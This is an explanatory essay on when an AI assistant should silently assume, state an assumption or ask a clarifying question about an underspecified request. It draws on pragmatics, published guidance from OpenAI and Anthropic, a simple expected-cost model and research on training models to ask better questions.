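# Which assumptions an AI assistant may make when a request leaves a choice open

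## What a request leaves open, and what can fill the gap

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. People ask assistants for recipes, contracts, medical advice and plane tickets, and they rarely state everything a good answer depends on. The assistant then has to assume the missing details or ask for them. The question is which assumptions it may make without telling the user, which it should mention, and when it should ask instead.

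The request "find me a good dinner recipe for six" is easy to understand, but it doesn't say whether any of the six has an allergy or avoids meat, what the person can spend, which country they will shop in, whether they measure in grams or cups, how much time they have, or how well they cook. Each of these could change which recipe is best, or whether the recipe works at all. For example, an American recipe may give the oven temperature in Fahrenheit, but a cook in Germany will have an oven marked in Celsius.

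### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An *ambiguous request* can be read in more than one way. In the recipe request, "for six" almost certainly means six people, but it could mean six o'clock. An *underspecified request* has a clear meaning but omits a fact or preference that the answer depends on. Even if "for six" is taken to mean six people, the recipe request is underspecified because it leaves out any allergies.

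In *QuestBench*, a set of test problems for language models, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) place ambiguity and underspecification at different stages of solving a problem. The solver first turns the words into a problem with known quantities, unknown quantities and rules that connect them. Ambiguity arises at this stage, because the same words can yield several different problems. The solver then works out the answer. Underspecification arises at this second stage, when the problem is clear but a value is missing. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1. The question is clear, but the solver can't answer it without x₀, the number of eggs she started with.

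A problem is underspecified if and only if the rules and the known values together don't determine the value of the target. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to problems with several missing facts. The target is known if it has the same value in every situation consistent with what the solver knows; otherwise, something is missing. For example, knowing that an animal can swim doesn't identify it, because it could be a penguin or a dolphin. The paper measures the size of the gap by the smallest number of further facts that is sure to settle the target, whatever the answers turn out to be. A lucky answer can settle it sooner. If the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle, learning that the animal has gills is enough to identify it as the shark.

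This definition fits a request for a dinner recipe badly. Janet's sum cannot be worked out without the number of eggs, and *LHAW* (2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks with details missing, likewise reserves the word "underspecification" for gaps that make a request unsolvable. But no single dinner is the right one, and an assistant can always return some recipe, such as satay, without knowing about the allergy. The broader sense is therefore more useful for everyday requests: the answer depends on the missing item if a different value would make a different answer better. In practice, *LHAW* also distinguishes degrees, letting agents attempt each incomplete task and then classing the gap as outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to how the agents behave and how much their end results differ.

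*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguity as one type of underspecification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in everyday speech people sometimes call an underspecified sentence ambiguous, such as "Jane's sister will come to visit" when Jane has several sisters, but many theorists keep ambiguity and underspecification apart. The distinction is useful in practice because readers notice the two in different ways.

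When a request is ambiguous, a careful reader can find both meanings in the wording, as with "for six". But if the user doesn't mention an allergy, nothing in the wording shows that it is missing. Huang and colleagues point out that users can do little to help because they seldom know what a model lacks, and that the model can build a confident answer on a detail nobody gave it. In a longer conversation, a menu, a shopping list and a timetable may all rest on one early guess about the oven, and an error in that guess surfaces only at the end, if at all. Huang and colleagues offer this as an argument for running their tests, but the tests do not compare ambiguous requests with incomplete ones.

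A model can also answer correctly when a request leaves out information it needs. In a side experiment, the same team gave Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, multiple-choice medical cases with only the patient's initial information and made it choose without asking questions. Across three question sets, it picked the right option in 58 to 69 percent of cases, compared with 86 to 91 percent when it had the full information. The opening complaint may have been enough to decide some of those cases. In the others, the model had only its *prior* to go on, a belief held before knowing anything about the particular case. For example, a host may assume that a dinner guest can eat wheat because most guests can, without knowing whether this one can. To keep such guesses from inflating the scores in their main tests, Huang and colleagues pose each problem several times with the same opening information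 but a different hidden answer, so a model that always picks the most likely answer gets the other versions wrong.

### Why people leave things out

Users sometimes leave out a detail because they don't know it matters. Li and colleagues observe that users may not know what information a task requires, and *LHAW* makes the same point about complex work in companies. For example, someone who has never cooked for a guest with coeliac disease does not think of soy sauce, which usually contains wheat.

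People leave out many other details because their requests normally work without them. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 86,052 questions with pictures from nine Korean online platforms, favouring those with an answer that the asker had accepted or that had drawn wide interest, and filtered them down to 653. One person posts a photograph of a fitting left behind by a ceiling hook and asks, "How do I remove this?" Another asks whether there are more than "those 3 baby dragons" without naming the game. Other forum members could usually tell what the asker wanted.

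The models of 2025 had more difficulty supplying the missing context. When the researchers rewrote each question to state it, the scores of six models rose by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0 to 57.6 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2 to 43.0. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original wording raised its score by 7.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the rewrite, presumably because a search needs something definite to search for. These figures probably overstate what a fuller question from an ordinary user would achieve. The rewrites also described what the pictures showed, so the models no longer had to recognise the game or the hook, and the filter had already removed questions that earlier models answered easily. The askers had reason to leave the context out, since they were writing for people who would look at the photograph and might well have played the game.

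*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of why speakers can leave things unsaid. The philosopher Paul Grice treated talk as a cooperative activity, and his maxim of quantity tells speakers to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, he wrote, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. He was less sure about forbidding extra information, since it might only waste time. But he noted that it could also mislead, because the hearer may suppose that it has some particular point. Stating everything therefore does not make a request clearer. For example, a request for "a dinner recipe for six people whose kitchen has electricity" would leave most readers wondering why electricity was mentioned.

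In *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* (2024), the linguist Stephen Levinson gives a reason why people leave so much for others to infer. Speech is slow to produce and quick to understand. Speakers across many languages average about 39 bits per second, while listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech played at three times its speed. Speakers make up the difference by meaning more than they say. His figures concern talk, but typing has a similar imbalance, since most people read much faster than they type.

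Levinson's book *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) sets out rules of thumb that let a hearer recover what a speaker leaves unsaid. Green's (2001) review of the book quotes one of them: "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." Told that the blue pyramid is on the red cube, a hearer pictures an ordinary pyramid resting directly on the cube. Told that "she opened the door", a hearer assumes that she turned the handle and pushed, whereas "she caused the door to open" suggests that something odd happened. If a man buys a lawnmower, pulls the cord and hears the motor start, a hearer assumes that the cord and motor are the lawnmower's. In the same way, "dinner recipe" implies food for human beings, a domestic kitchen and ingredients that a shop sells. Making some assumptions without mentioning them is part of knowing the language, and an assistant that asked whether the six diners were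 human would have failed to understand the request.

Another of Levinson's rules is "What isn't said, isn't". By that rule, silence about allergies suggests that there are none, but this inference is less reliable. Levinson describes how it can go wrong. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 052, near New York, repeatedly told air traffic control that they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but they never used the word "emergency". The controllers concluded, as hearers normally would, that the situation was not critical. The plane crashed on Long Island, and seventy-three people died.

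New information can cancel inferences of this sort without contradiction. If the recipe request adds "on a camp stove", the assistant no longer assumes an oven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* gives the logical form: from "x is an A" and "A's are normally B", one may conclude "presumably x is B", until something shows otherwise. It also describes a long dispute about how hearers make these inferences. Levinson holds that the wording triggers the default whatever the context. Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston reject such defaults and treat the same inferences as reasoning from context. Experiments so far suggest that reasoning plays a larger role than theorists first assumed, though some readings may still be automatic.

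The dispute matters in practice because, if context fills the gap, the right default depends on who is asking. Potts (2025), in *Introduction to pragmatics*, teaches that the principles are the same everywhere, but that people with different backgrounds use them to fill in different things. He borrows Levinson's comparison of an utterance to a few sketched lines that the viewer completes into a scene. A cook in Seoul and a cook in Minnesota will fill in "dinner" differently. Of the questions that Choi and colleagues collected, 23.7 percent called for specifically Korean knowledge. Two neighbours can rely on shared assumptions, but an assistant with users in every country often has to work out which assumptions apply. Grice's account also does not cover the soy sauce example, because it explains what speakers leave out when they trust the hearer to supply it, and a person who has never thought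 about wheat is not trusting anyone to supply it.

### Gaps of fact and gaps of preference

Which country the cook will shop in is a gap of fact. The answer doesn't depend on what the cook wants, and evidence such as the language of the request or the location of the phone can help establish it. Whether dinner should be cheap or fast is a gap of preference. Only the cook can settle that, and may not do so until there are two recipes to compare. Li and colleagues test only problems with a definite solution, partly because there is no single right question to ask about preferences, so an examiner cannot mark a model's question right or wrong. Some gaps involve both fact and preference, such as a budget, which depends on how much money the cook has and how much the evening is worth to them.

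A *default* is the value that an assistant supplies for something the user left open. It can come from four sources. A *base rate* is how common a fact is in a given group. Few people are allergic to celery, so the assistant assumes that none of these six people is. A *majority default* is based on what most people would want, such as a single main course rather than a tasting menu. An *inferred preference* is what the assistant concludes this user wants from context or history. If the user asked for vegetarian lunches all last week, the assistant looks for a vegetarian dinner. A *professional norm* is what a competent member of the relevant profession would ordinarily do without being told. For example, a caterer allows a little extra for second helpings. These sources can conflict, as when most people would be happy with chicken but this user's history suggests they would prefer lentils.

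### Four ways to respond

Whatever the source, the assistant still has to decide what to do about the gap in its reply.

| Response | What it means | On the recipe request |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | The assistant fills the gap and does not tell the user | A chicken traybake, with no remark about meat |
| Stated assumption | It fills the gap and says so, so that the user can correct it | The same traybake, with the note "this assumes everyone eats meat" |
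| Conditional answer | It covers several possibilities | "If everyone eats meat, make the traybake; if not, make the chickpea curry" |
| Clarifying question | It asks before filling the gap, or instead of filling it | "Does anyone avoid meat?" |

One reply can combine unstated assumptions, stated assumptions and questions. An assistant giving a recipe might list the quantities in grams without comment, mention that it has assumed the user has an oven, and ask about allergies before going further. These approaches differ in how much time and effort they require from the user and how much risk they carry.

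When an assistant fills a gap without saying so, the user cannot tell from the reply whether it made a choice at all. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, into "unaware", "assume" and "ask". "Unaware" was the most frequent label for every agent tested. It covers any reply that goes ahead without explicitly recognising the gap, so it would include replies from an agent that noticed the gap but judged it too small to mention, as well as from one that never noticed it.

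## When to assume, when to say so and when to ask

An assistant that notices a gap in a request must either make an assumption silently, make one and say so, or ask the user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published guidance on how to choose.

### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, contains two rules that apply to almost every incomplete request. The model should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and so avoid trivial questions. It should also weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user".

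In practice, the model first tries to fill the gap from context or from trusted sources, such as the user's files or the web, and asks the user only if it is still unsure. Even then, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the task is too unclear to attempt or a mistake would be too serious. OpenAI prefers that the model state an assumption the user can correct rather than ask a trivial question. Where possible, the model should ask and start work at the same time. For example, it could look for recipes that suit most people while it waits to hear about allergies.

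The average person is only a starting point. OpenAI also tells the model not to make strong assumptions about a user's goals, and lets even implied instructions from the user override the default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. One reason to write them down is that the model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely shows the user's full situation or what the answer is for. Another is that people can predict a published default, so they know when to ask for something else.

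OpenAI gives these rules different levels of authority. The rule on assumptions and questions is a "guideline", the lowest level, which context alone can override. For example, a user who writes "just pick one, I'm in a hurry" has in effect told the model not to ask questions. The rule on side effects, meaning what the model's actions change in the world, is at the highest level, "root", which neither users nor developers can override. It requires a model that acts for someone to keep irreversible effects to a minimum. A user can still tell the model to delete a file, but can't tell it to stop being careful about deletions in general.

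OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The user hasn't said how many unopened issues make a newsletter unread, or whether a voucher from a favourite shop counts as promotional. OpenAI wants the model to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The model may still misjudge which emails are promotional, but the user can easily recover archived ones.

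This wording comes from the version of October 27, 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for models that did not reason before answering. The notes mention no change to the rule on assumptions and questions, though they refer to other small changes without listing them.

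### Four worked examples

OpenAI illustrates the rule with example requests, each with a good and a bad reply. It calls most of the requests ambiguous, but by the definitions above, the first two are ambiguous and the other two are underspecified.

When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota, the model should guess and say so. It should list colleges in Rochester, New York, name the state, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, rather than ask which city they mean.

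Another user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean the San Francisco Giants in baseball, the New York Giants in American football or the Yomiuri Giants in Japanese baseball. A good reply is to ask which team the user means, although OpenAI would also accept a comprehensive answer. If the model's memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, the model should give that team's roster without asking. Giving that roster without such a memory is a violation, which OpenAI labels "Guessing without any context".

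OpenAI does not explain why these two requests call for different replies. A wrong guess would be easy to notice in either case, since the bad Giants reply names its team and a football fan would see the mistake as quickly as someone in Minnesota would with the colleges. The most likely explanation is that the Rochester guess has a better chance of being right. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and probably the one most people mean, while three well-known teams are called the Giants, and which one a person means depends on the country and the season. The good Rochester reply also invites a correction, unlike the bad Giants reply.

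The third user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband. OpenAI wants the model to ask about the tone and any special memories. Its example of a bad reply is a sentimental draft with a blank for the husband's name, because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". The model has good reason to ask about memories, which only the couple know. It has less reason to ask about the tone, because it could write a few romantic lines and a few funny ones, and ask for a memory to add to whichever the user prefers. That would also fit OpenAI's advice to ask and start work at the same time.

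In the fourth example, a developer, someone who builds software on top of the model, supplies a short Python function that reads a settings file and asks for it in JavaScript, with nothing in the reply except valid code. JavaScript runs both in web browsers and on servers, and code that reads a file in one may fail in the other. In the bad reply, the assistant asks where the code will run. In the good one, it assumes Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and states this in a comment at the top of the code. Computers ignore comments, so the reply is still valid code, and any programmer who opens it can see the assumption. A question would have broken the developer's instruction, and it might have gone unanswered, because the reply may go straight into another program with nobody watching.

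Sometimes the model can avoid the choice. If a user wants to know what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure and doesn't mention the nurse's sex, the model can write "your nurse" each time instead of using a pronoun.

Publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI writes the Model Spec partly as a target, so the document usually runs up to three months ahead of how its current models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Because each clause had fewer than three conversations on average, these totals are weak evidence about any one rule, including the rule on asking questions.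 The tests also leave out tasks in which the model takes actions, where a wrong assumption can do the most damage.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic gives broader guidance in its constitution, a January 2026 document on how Claude should act and why. It wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards". If someone asks for a dinner recipe for six, Claude would read the request too literally if it gave a recipe that served six but took nine hours, and too liberally if it planned a three-course menu with wine. An unstated standard might be that an ordinary supermarket sells the ingredients.

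Anthropic's most specific guidance on stopping to ask concerns long tasks that Claude carries out alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on such tasks, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

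The two companies therefore give similar advice, though OpenAI's examples make its rules easier to check. Both advise weighing the drawbacks of each option, but neither quantifies them.

### The cost of each response

A simple calculation shows how that weighing might work. Suppose the assistant has one gap to fill and a best guess about what belongs there. Six quantities then matter:

- p is the chance that the guess is right.
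- L is the loss if the guess is wrong and nobody corrects it.
- s is the cost to the user of reading a stated assumption.
- r is the chance that the user catches a wrong assumption after the assistant has stated it.
- c is the cost of correcting the error once the user has caught it.
- a is the cost of asking, including the delay.

A silent default does harm only when the guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. For simplicity, assume that the user never discovers the error in time. The expected cost of silence is then

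(1 − p)L.

If the assistant states its assumption, the user pays s for reading it whether or not the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the user either misses the error and loses L, or catches it and pays c. The expected cost is

s + (1 − p)[(1 − r)L + rc].

Asking costs a. This assumes that the user knows the answer and that the assistant then uses it correctly.

Subtracting the cost of stating from the cost of silence gives the condition under which a stated assumption is better than a silent one:

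(1 − p)r(L − c) > s.

A note stating an assumption is worth including if the user's expected saving is greater than the effort of reading the note. The expected saving is the chance that the note leads the user to catch an error, multiplied by what the user saves by catching it.

As an illustration, suppose that reading a note takes the user three seconds (s = 0.05), answering a question takes thirty (a = 0.5), and users catch nine in ten wrong assumptions (r = 0.9). Every burden on the user is measured in minutes of their time.

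Suppose the assistant gives a recipe in grams without knowing whether the cook has scales, and this guess is right nine times in ten. If it is wrong, the cook spends two minutes looking up conversions, or half a minute asking for the recipe in cups. In a second case, the cook has already mentioned "250 g of rice", so the guess is almost certainly right. In a third, the assistant is booking a caterer and must pay a non-refundable deposit for a date it has guessed. A wrong date loses the user 500 minutes, about a working day, whether or not the user notices the mistake afterwards.

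| Situation | p | L | c | Silent default | Stated assumption | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe in grams, nothing known about the kitchen | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.5 | State |
| Recipe in grams, cook has already used grams | 0.999 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.5 | Stay silent |
| Non-refundable deposit for a guessed date | 0.9 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50.05 | 0.5 | Ask |

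For the recipe, stating the assumption is best when the guess has between about a 31 and a 96 percent chance of being right. Below that range asking is better, and above it assuming silently is better. If the assistant could only ask or assume silently, it should ask whenever the guess is less than 75 percent likely to be right. Being able to state the guess therefore removes much of the case for asking, provided that mistakes do little harm. This supports OpenAI's advice to attempt most tasks.

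For the deposit, a note doesn't help because L and c are equal. The money has gone by the time the user reads the note, and the three seconds of reading make stating the assumption slightly worse than saying nothing. An assistant can instead announce its plan and wait for approval before it pays, as OpenAI recommends for a business trip to London. This counts as a question in the calculation, because the user has to reply before anything happens. The assistant can also change the action by making a refundable booking, which lowers both L and c, much as archiving does for the emails.

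The calculation fits OpenAI's advice on the Giants less well. If a wrong roster is as bad as a recipe in the wrong units, and all three teams are equally likely, guessing and saying so has an expected loss of about 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 for asking. But "Which Giants?" takes only a word to answer. If the loss from asking is 0.2, or twelve seconds, the assistant should ask whenever its guess is less than about 77 percent likely to be right. That threshold would separate the two examples if most people who mention Rochester mean the one in New York and no single team accounts for most questions about the Giants.

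The result also depends heavily on r, the share of wrong assumptions the user catches because of the note. In the recipe case with no information about the kitchen, the note is worth reading only if r is above one third. A note at the end of a long answer, where few people will see it, might not be worth the time it takes to read. Whether people notice such notes is an empirical question, and 0.9 may be too high for r.

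With a conditional answer, the user doesn't have to reply but does have to read material that doesn't apply to them. The answer meets their need as long as one of the versions fits. Giving each quantity in both grams and cups adds a few seconds of reading at most, so it could be the best response when the assistant knows nothing about the kitchen. A complete second recipe for vegetarians might take a minute to read, which is longer than it takes to answer "Does anyone avoid meat?"

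### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats gaps one at a time, but requests usually have several. Ten independent guesses that are each right nine times in ten will all be right only about 35 percent of the time. An assistant could therefore judge every gap too small to mention and still get something wrong in most of its answers. If it states all ten assumptions, the user has more to read and is less likely to spot the one that is wrong. But one good question can fill several gaps. For example, knowing which country the cook lives in also helps the assistant guess the units, the likely shops and the names of the ingredients.

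The formula also holds only if the user can answer. Many cooks don't know whether their oven is a fan oven, which affects the temperature, so asking them takes up their time without settling the choice. If a question settles the choice only with probability v, the expected loss from asking is a plus (1 − v) times the loss from the best remaining response. A question that works half the time is still well worth asking when a mistake would waste 500 minutes. For the recipe, stating the assumption was already better than asking, and the chance that the user can't answer makes asking worse still.

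Questions also become more burdensome as they add up. People may happily answer one question about dinner and give up at the sixth. OpenAI warns that when assistants act for their users, too many requests to confirm trivial steps could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user with this habit would approve a non-refundable deposit as automatically as a trivial step, so asking would no longer protect them.

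A wrong guess can also harm people other than the user. Answering a question about allergies takes the cook's time, but a guest suffers if the assistant guesses wrong. An assistant that considered only the cook's time would ask too rarely. OpenAI tells its models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties and to prefer actions that cause little disruption to people who aren't using the assistant. It does not say how much weight to give these people.

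Even among users, an average can hide how the errors are distributed. If p is 0.9, every user might get one wrong guess in ten, or one user in ten might get a wrong guess every time. The second case is more likely when the default is based on what most people are like, because a cook who has no scales this week will probably have none next week. The formula gives the same result in both cases, though many people will find the second less fair.

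Finally, the assistant has to estimate p itself. If it is too confident, it will stay silent when it should state its assumption, and state it when it should ask. The calculation doesn't help with gaps the assistant doesn't notice.

### Training models to ask better questions

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the quality of the question. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a standard idea in decision theory, the value of information. A question is worth the improvement that its answer is expected to bring to the result. With the conversation so far taken as given, the value of a question q is

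V(q) = E over answers o [ max over y of E(U(y) | q, o) ] − max over y of E(U(y)).

Here y is a result the assistant could produce, U(y) is how much the user would value it, and E means the expected value. The first term is the expected value of the best result the assistant could choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the expected value of the best result it could choose without asking. A question has no value if the assistant would produce the same result whatever the user said. In the deposit example, the right answer would save an expected 50 minutes, far more than the half minute the question takes.

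Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. For most pictures the food probably matters more, but in an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table does. The assistant has to predict which missing detail matters most before it knows any of them.

The researchers tested whether a model could learn to do this. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and split each one into individual details. They hid between 1 and 15 of these and rewrote the rest as a short, natural request. A second model played the user. It had the full description and answered the assistant's questions, but had instructions not to volunteer anything else. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, asked its questions and then wrote a final description of the picture. A third model checked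 what share of the hidden details this description contained, and that share was the assistant's reward in training.

The main test used 78 photographs that the model had not trained on, and allowed one question for each hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2 percent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 percent, so the trained model had not become better at guessing. Asking therefore gained the untrained model about one extra detail for every eight questions, and the trained model about two for every three. An assistant whose questions help as little as the untrained model's will often do better to state a guess.

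The models were worse at deciding when to stop. In another test, they could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, or stop sooner. The trained models stopped too early, getting answers to between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points less. This is not very surprising, because training had fixed the number of questions and so gave the models no practice in deciding whether to ask another. The reward didn't penalize questions either, so the models learned more about which questions to ask than about when one is worth asking.

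The team also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users and a fixed number of questions, it recovered 65.9 percent of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1 percent. Training also made each question about 22 to 37 words longer when the number of questions was fixed, so a count of questions understates how much the user has to read.

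Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 76 people and 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, people got significantly closer matches than with the untrained one, answered fewer questions and spent less time overall, even though the trained assistant's questions had been longer in the simulations. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to real people. However, the participants had seen the picture they were trying to reproduce, so they could answer almost any question about it. Someone who wants "a nice picture for the kitchen" may have no opinion about the table until they see one.

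An earlier study, *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied a similar method to professional writing. It used 519 task templates that 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine and law, had helped create. The assistant saw the aim of each task and the facts supplied for it, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document. It could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who knew both, and GPT-4o then wrote the document from what the assistant had learned.

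The training rewarded any question whose answer drew on at least one hidden sentence. This is easier to measure than the quality of a long document, but it gives a question about a minor heading the same reward as one about the central method. The final documents still improved. When a model judged them against a list of requirements, the average share met rose from 0.50 with the untrained assistant, Qwen-2.5-7B, to 0.65 with the trained one. GPT-4o scored 0.51 when it asked its own questions. Fine-tuning on invented example conversations left both Qwen and GPT-4o slightly below their original scores. Human judges also preferred the trained assistant's questions, by a margin of 42 percent, and the resulting outlines, by 28 percent.

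The benefit varied widely by subject. In social science, the trained assistant scored 0.83, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o writing without asking any questions. In the humanities, the scores were 0.71 and 0.40. In technology, they were 0.53 and 0.41, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.52 without the special training.

The hidden information in this study was mostly expert knowledge of how to do the job, and the simulated user always had it available. A professional who delegates a familiar report could answer questions about how to do it. A tenant who wants help with a letter to a landlord probably couldn't say what the letter has to contain, and may be using the assistant for that reason. The assistant would then have to rely on its own knowledge of what such letters normally include.

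## Statistical base rates

When an assistant has to guess and knows little about the user, the natural guess is whatever is most common among people like them. The assistant starts from the base rate of each possibility in some group, adjusts it for any cues in the request, and goes ahead with the most likely value. A language model rarely writes out this calculation, but the calculation shows what a well-founded guess would look like.

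### From a frequency to a default

As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests in English for recipes that need an oven temperature. Of the cooks who sent them, 700 have Fahrenheit ovens and 300 have Celsius ovens. If the assistant knows only this, it should assume Fahrenheit, which will be right 70 percent of the time.

The spelling in a request is a cue to which temperature scale the cook's oven uses. Suppose 90 percent of the 300 Celsius cooks write "flavour", but only 5 percent of the 700 Fahrenheit cooks do. That makes 270 Celsius cooks and 35 Fahrenheit cooks, so 88.5 percent of the people who write "flavour" have Celsius ovens. The default for requests that contain "flavour" should therefore switch to Celsius.

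The general formula for this adjustment is Bayes' rule. If H is the possibility in question (a Celsius oven) and E is the cue (the spelling "flavour"), then

P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)].

P(H) is the base rate, and P(H | E) is the probability of H after the assistant sees the cue. With the figures above, P(H | E) is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.305, or 0.885 again.

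Odds are often easier to work with. Before the assistant looks at the spelling, the odds of a Celsius oven are 3 to 7. Celsius cooks are 18 times as likely as Fahrenheit cooks to write "flavour", so the odds become 54 to 7. Suppose the request also mentions "a stick of butter", and that among people who write "flavour", Fahrenheit cooks are ten times as likely to use that phrase. The odds fall to 5.4 to 7, or about a 44 percent chance of Celsius, so the assistant goes back to assuming Fahrenheit. The writer may be Canadian, since many Canadians write "flavour" and bake in Fahrenheit. The assistant has to measure the second cue among people who already show the first, because a ratio taken from cooks in general could count the same information twice.

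A cue has to be strong to overturn a lopsided base rate, and people often overestimate how strong it is. Tamar Szabó Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) takes an example from a CIA manual. At twilight during the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane, and the pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identifies such aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. Out of every 100 fighters, the pilot will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The chance that the attacker was Cambodian is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 percent. Most people who try the problem put it well above half, and many put it near 80 percent.

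Assuming the most likely value is also safe only when the possible mistakes are about equally bad. Suppose one person in fifty is allergic to peanuts. For each of six dinner guests, the most likely value is "no allergy", but there is about an 11 percent chance that at least one of them is allergic, if their allergies are unrelated. An assistant that assumed no guest was allergic could suggest satay, which is often served with peanut sauce, and put somebody at risk.

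### The choice of group

In the oven example, the base rate came from people who write in English and want a recipe with plenty of flavour. The same cook belongs to many other groups, each with its own rate. Suppose the cook is a British student renting a flat in Chicago. Most British cooks have Celsius ovens, and most Chicago kitchens have Fahrenheit ones. The Chicago rate is the better guide because the oven came with the flat, but to see this the assistant has to know something about how people get their ovens, which neither rate includes.

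Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The reference class is the group from which someone takes a frequency, and different classes can give very different probabilities for the same individual. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, argues that the problem affects not only theories that define probability as frequency but also the other main theories, except versions too uninformative to guide anyone's decisions. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, there is no single probability that the student has a Celsius oven, only a probability given that the student is British, another given that the kitchen is in Chicago, and so on. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which of these probabilities a person should act on.

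Even with Bayes' rule, someone has to choose the starting group and decide which cues to count. Using every cue at once can leave a group too small to have statistics, since there may be only one British student in Chicago who writes "flavour" and asks for dinner for six. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. This doesn't settle which group to use when there are good figures for British cooks and for Chicago kitchens but none for British cooks in Chicago.

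A widely used assistant makes many predictions at once, which gives it an advantage over a person making a single guess. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem becomes less severe at that scale and that purely statistical tools can keep it small. For example, an assistant's developer could check whether guesses made with 88 percent confidence are right about 88 percent of the time, both overall and among Canadians, students or people who mention butter. But the paper also holds that such tools can't determine the right probability for one individual. The developer may know that the guesses are sound overall and still have no uniquely correct figure for the student in Chicago.

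### Why "her" is a mistake

If a patient asks about "my nurse", an assistant that calls the nurse "her" would probably be correct, but OpenAI counts this as a violation. It lists the example under the heading "Avoid making unnecessary assumptions" without further explanation.

Using "her" for a nurse is a better guess than the one about the Chicago oven. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 87.3 percent of registered nurses in 2025. The figure averages eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data in October. A cue in the request would have to be about seven times as common among patients with male nurses as among patients with female nurses before "him" became the better guess.

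The right group to use is uncertain here too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that women make up 90.5 percent of nurse practitioners and 89.9 percent of licensed practical and vocational nurses, who have shorter training. Before a procedure, "my nurse" could also mean a nurse anaesthetist, an occupation with only about 25,000 members for which the Bureau publishes no percentage. Patients may also use "nurse" for other staff, such as surgical technologists, of whom 77.3 percent are women. These figures are all for the United States, and the user may live elsewhere.

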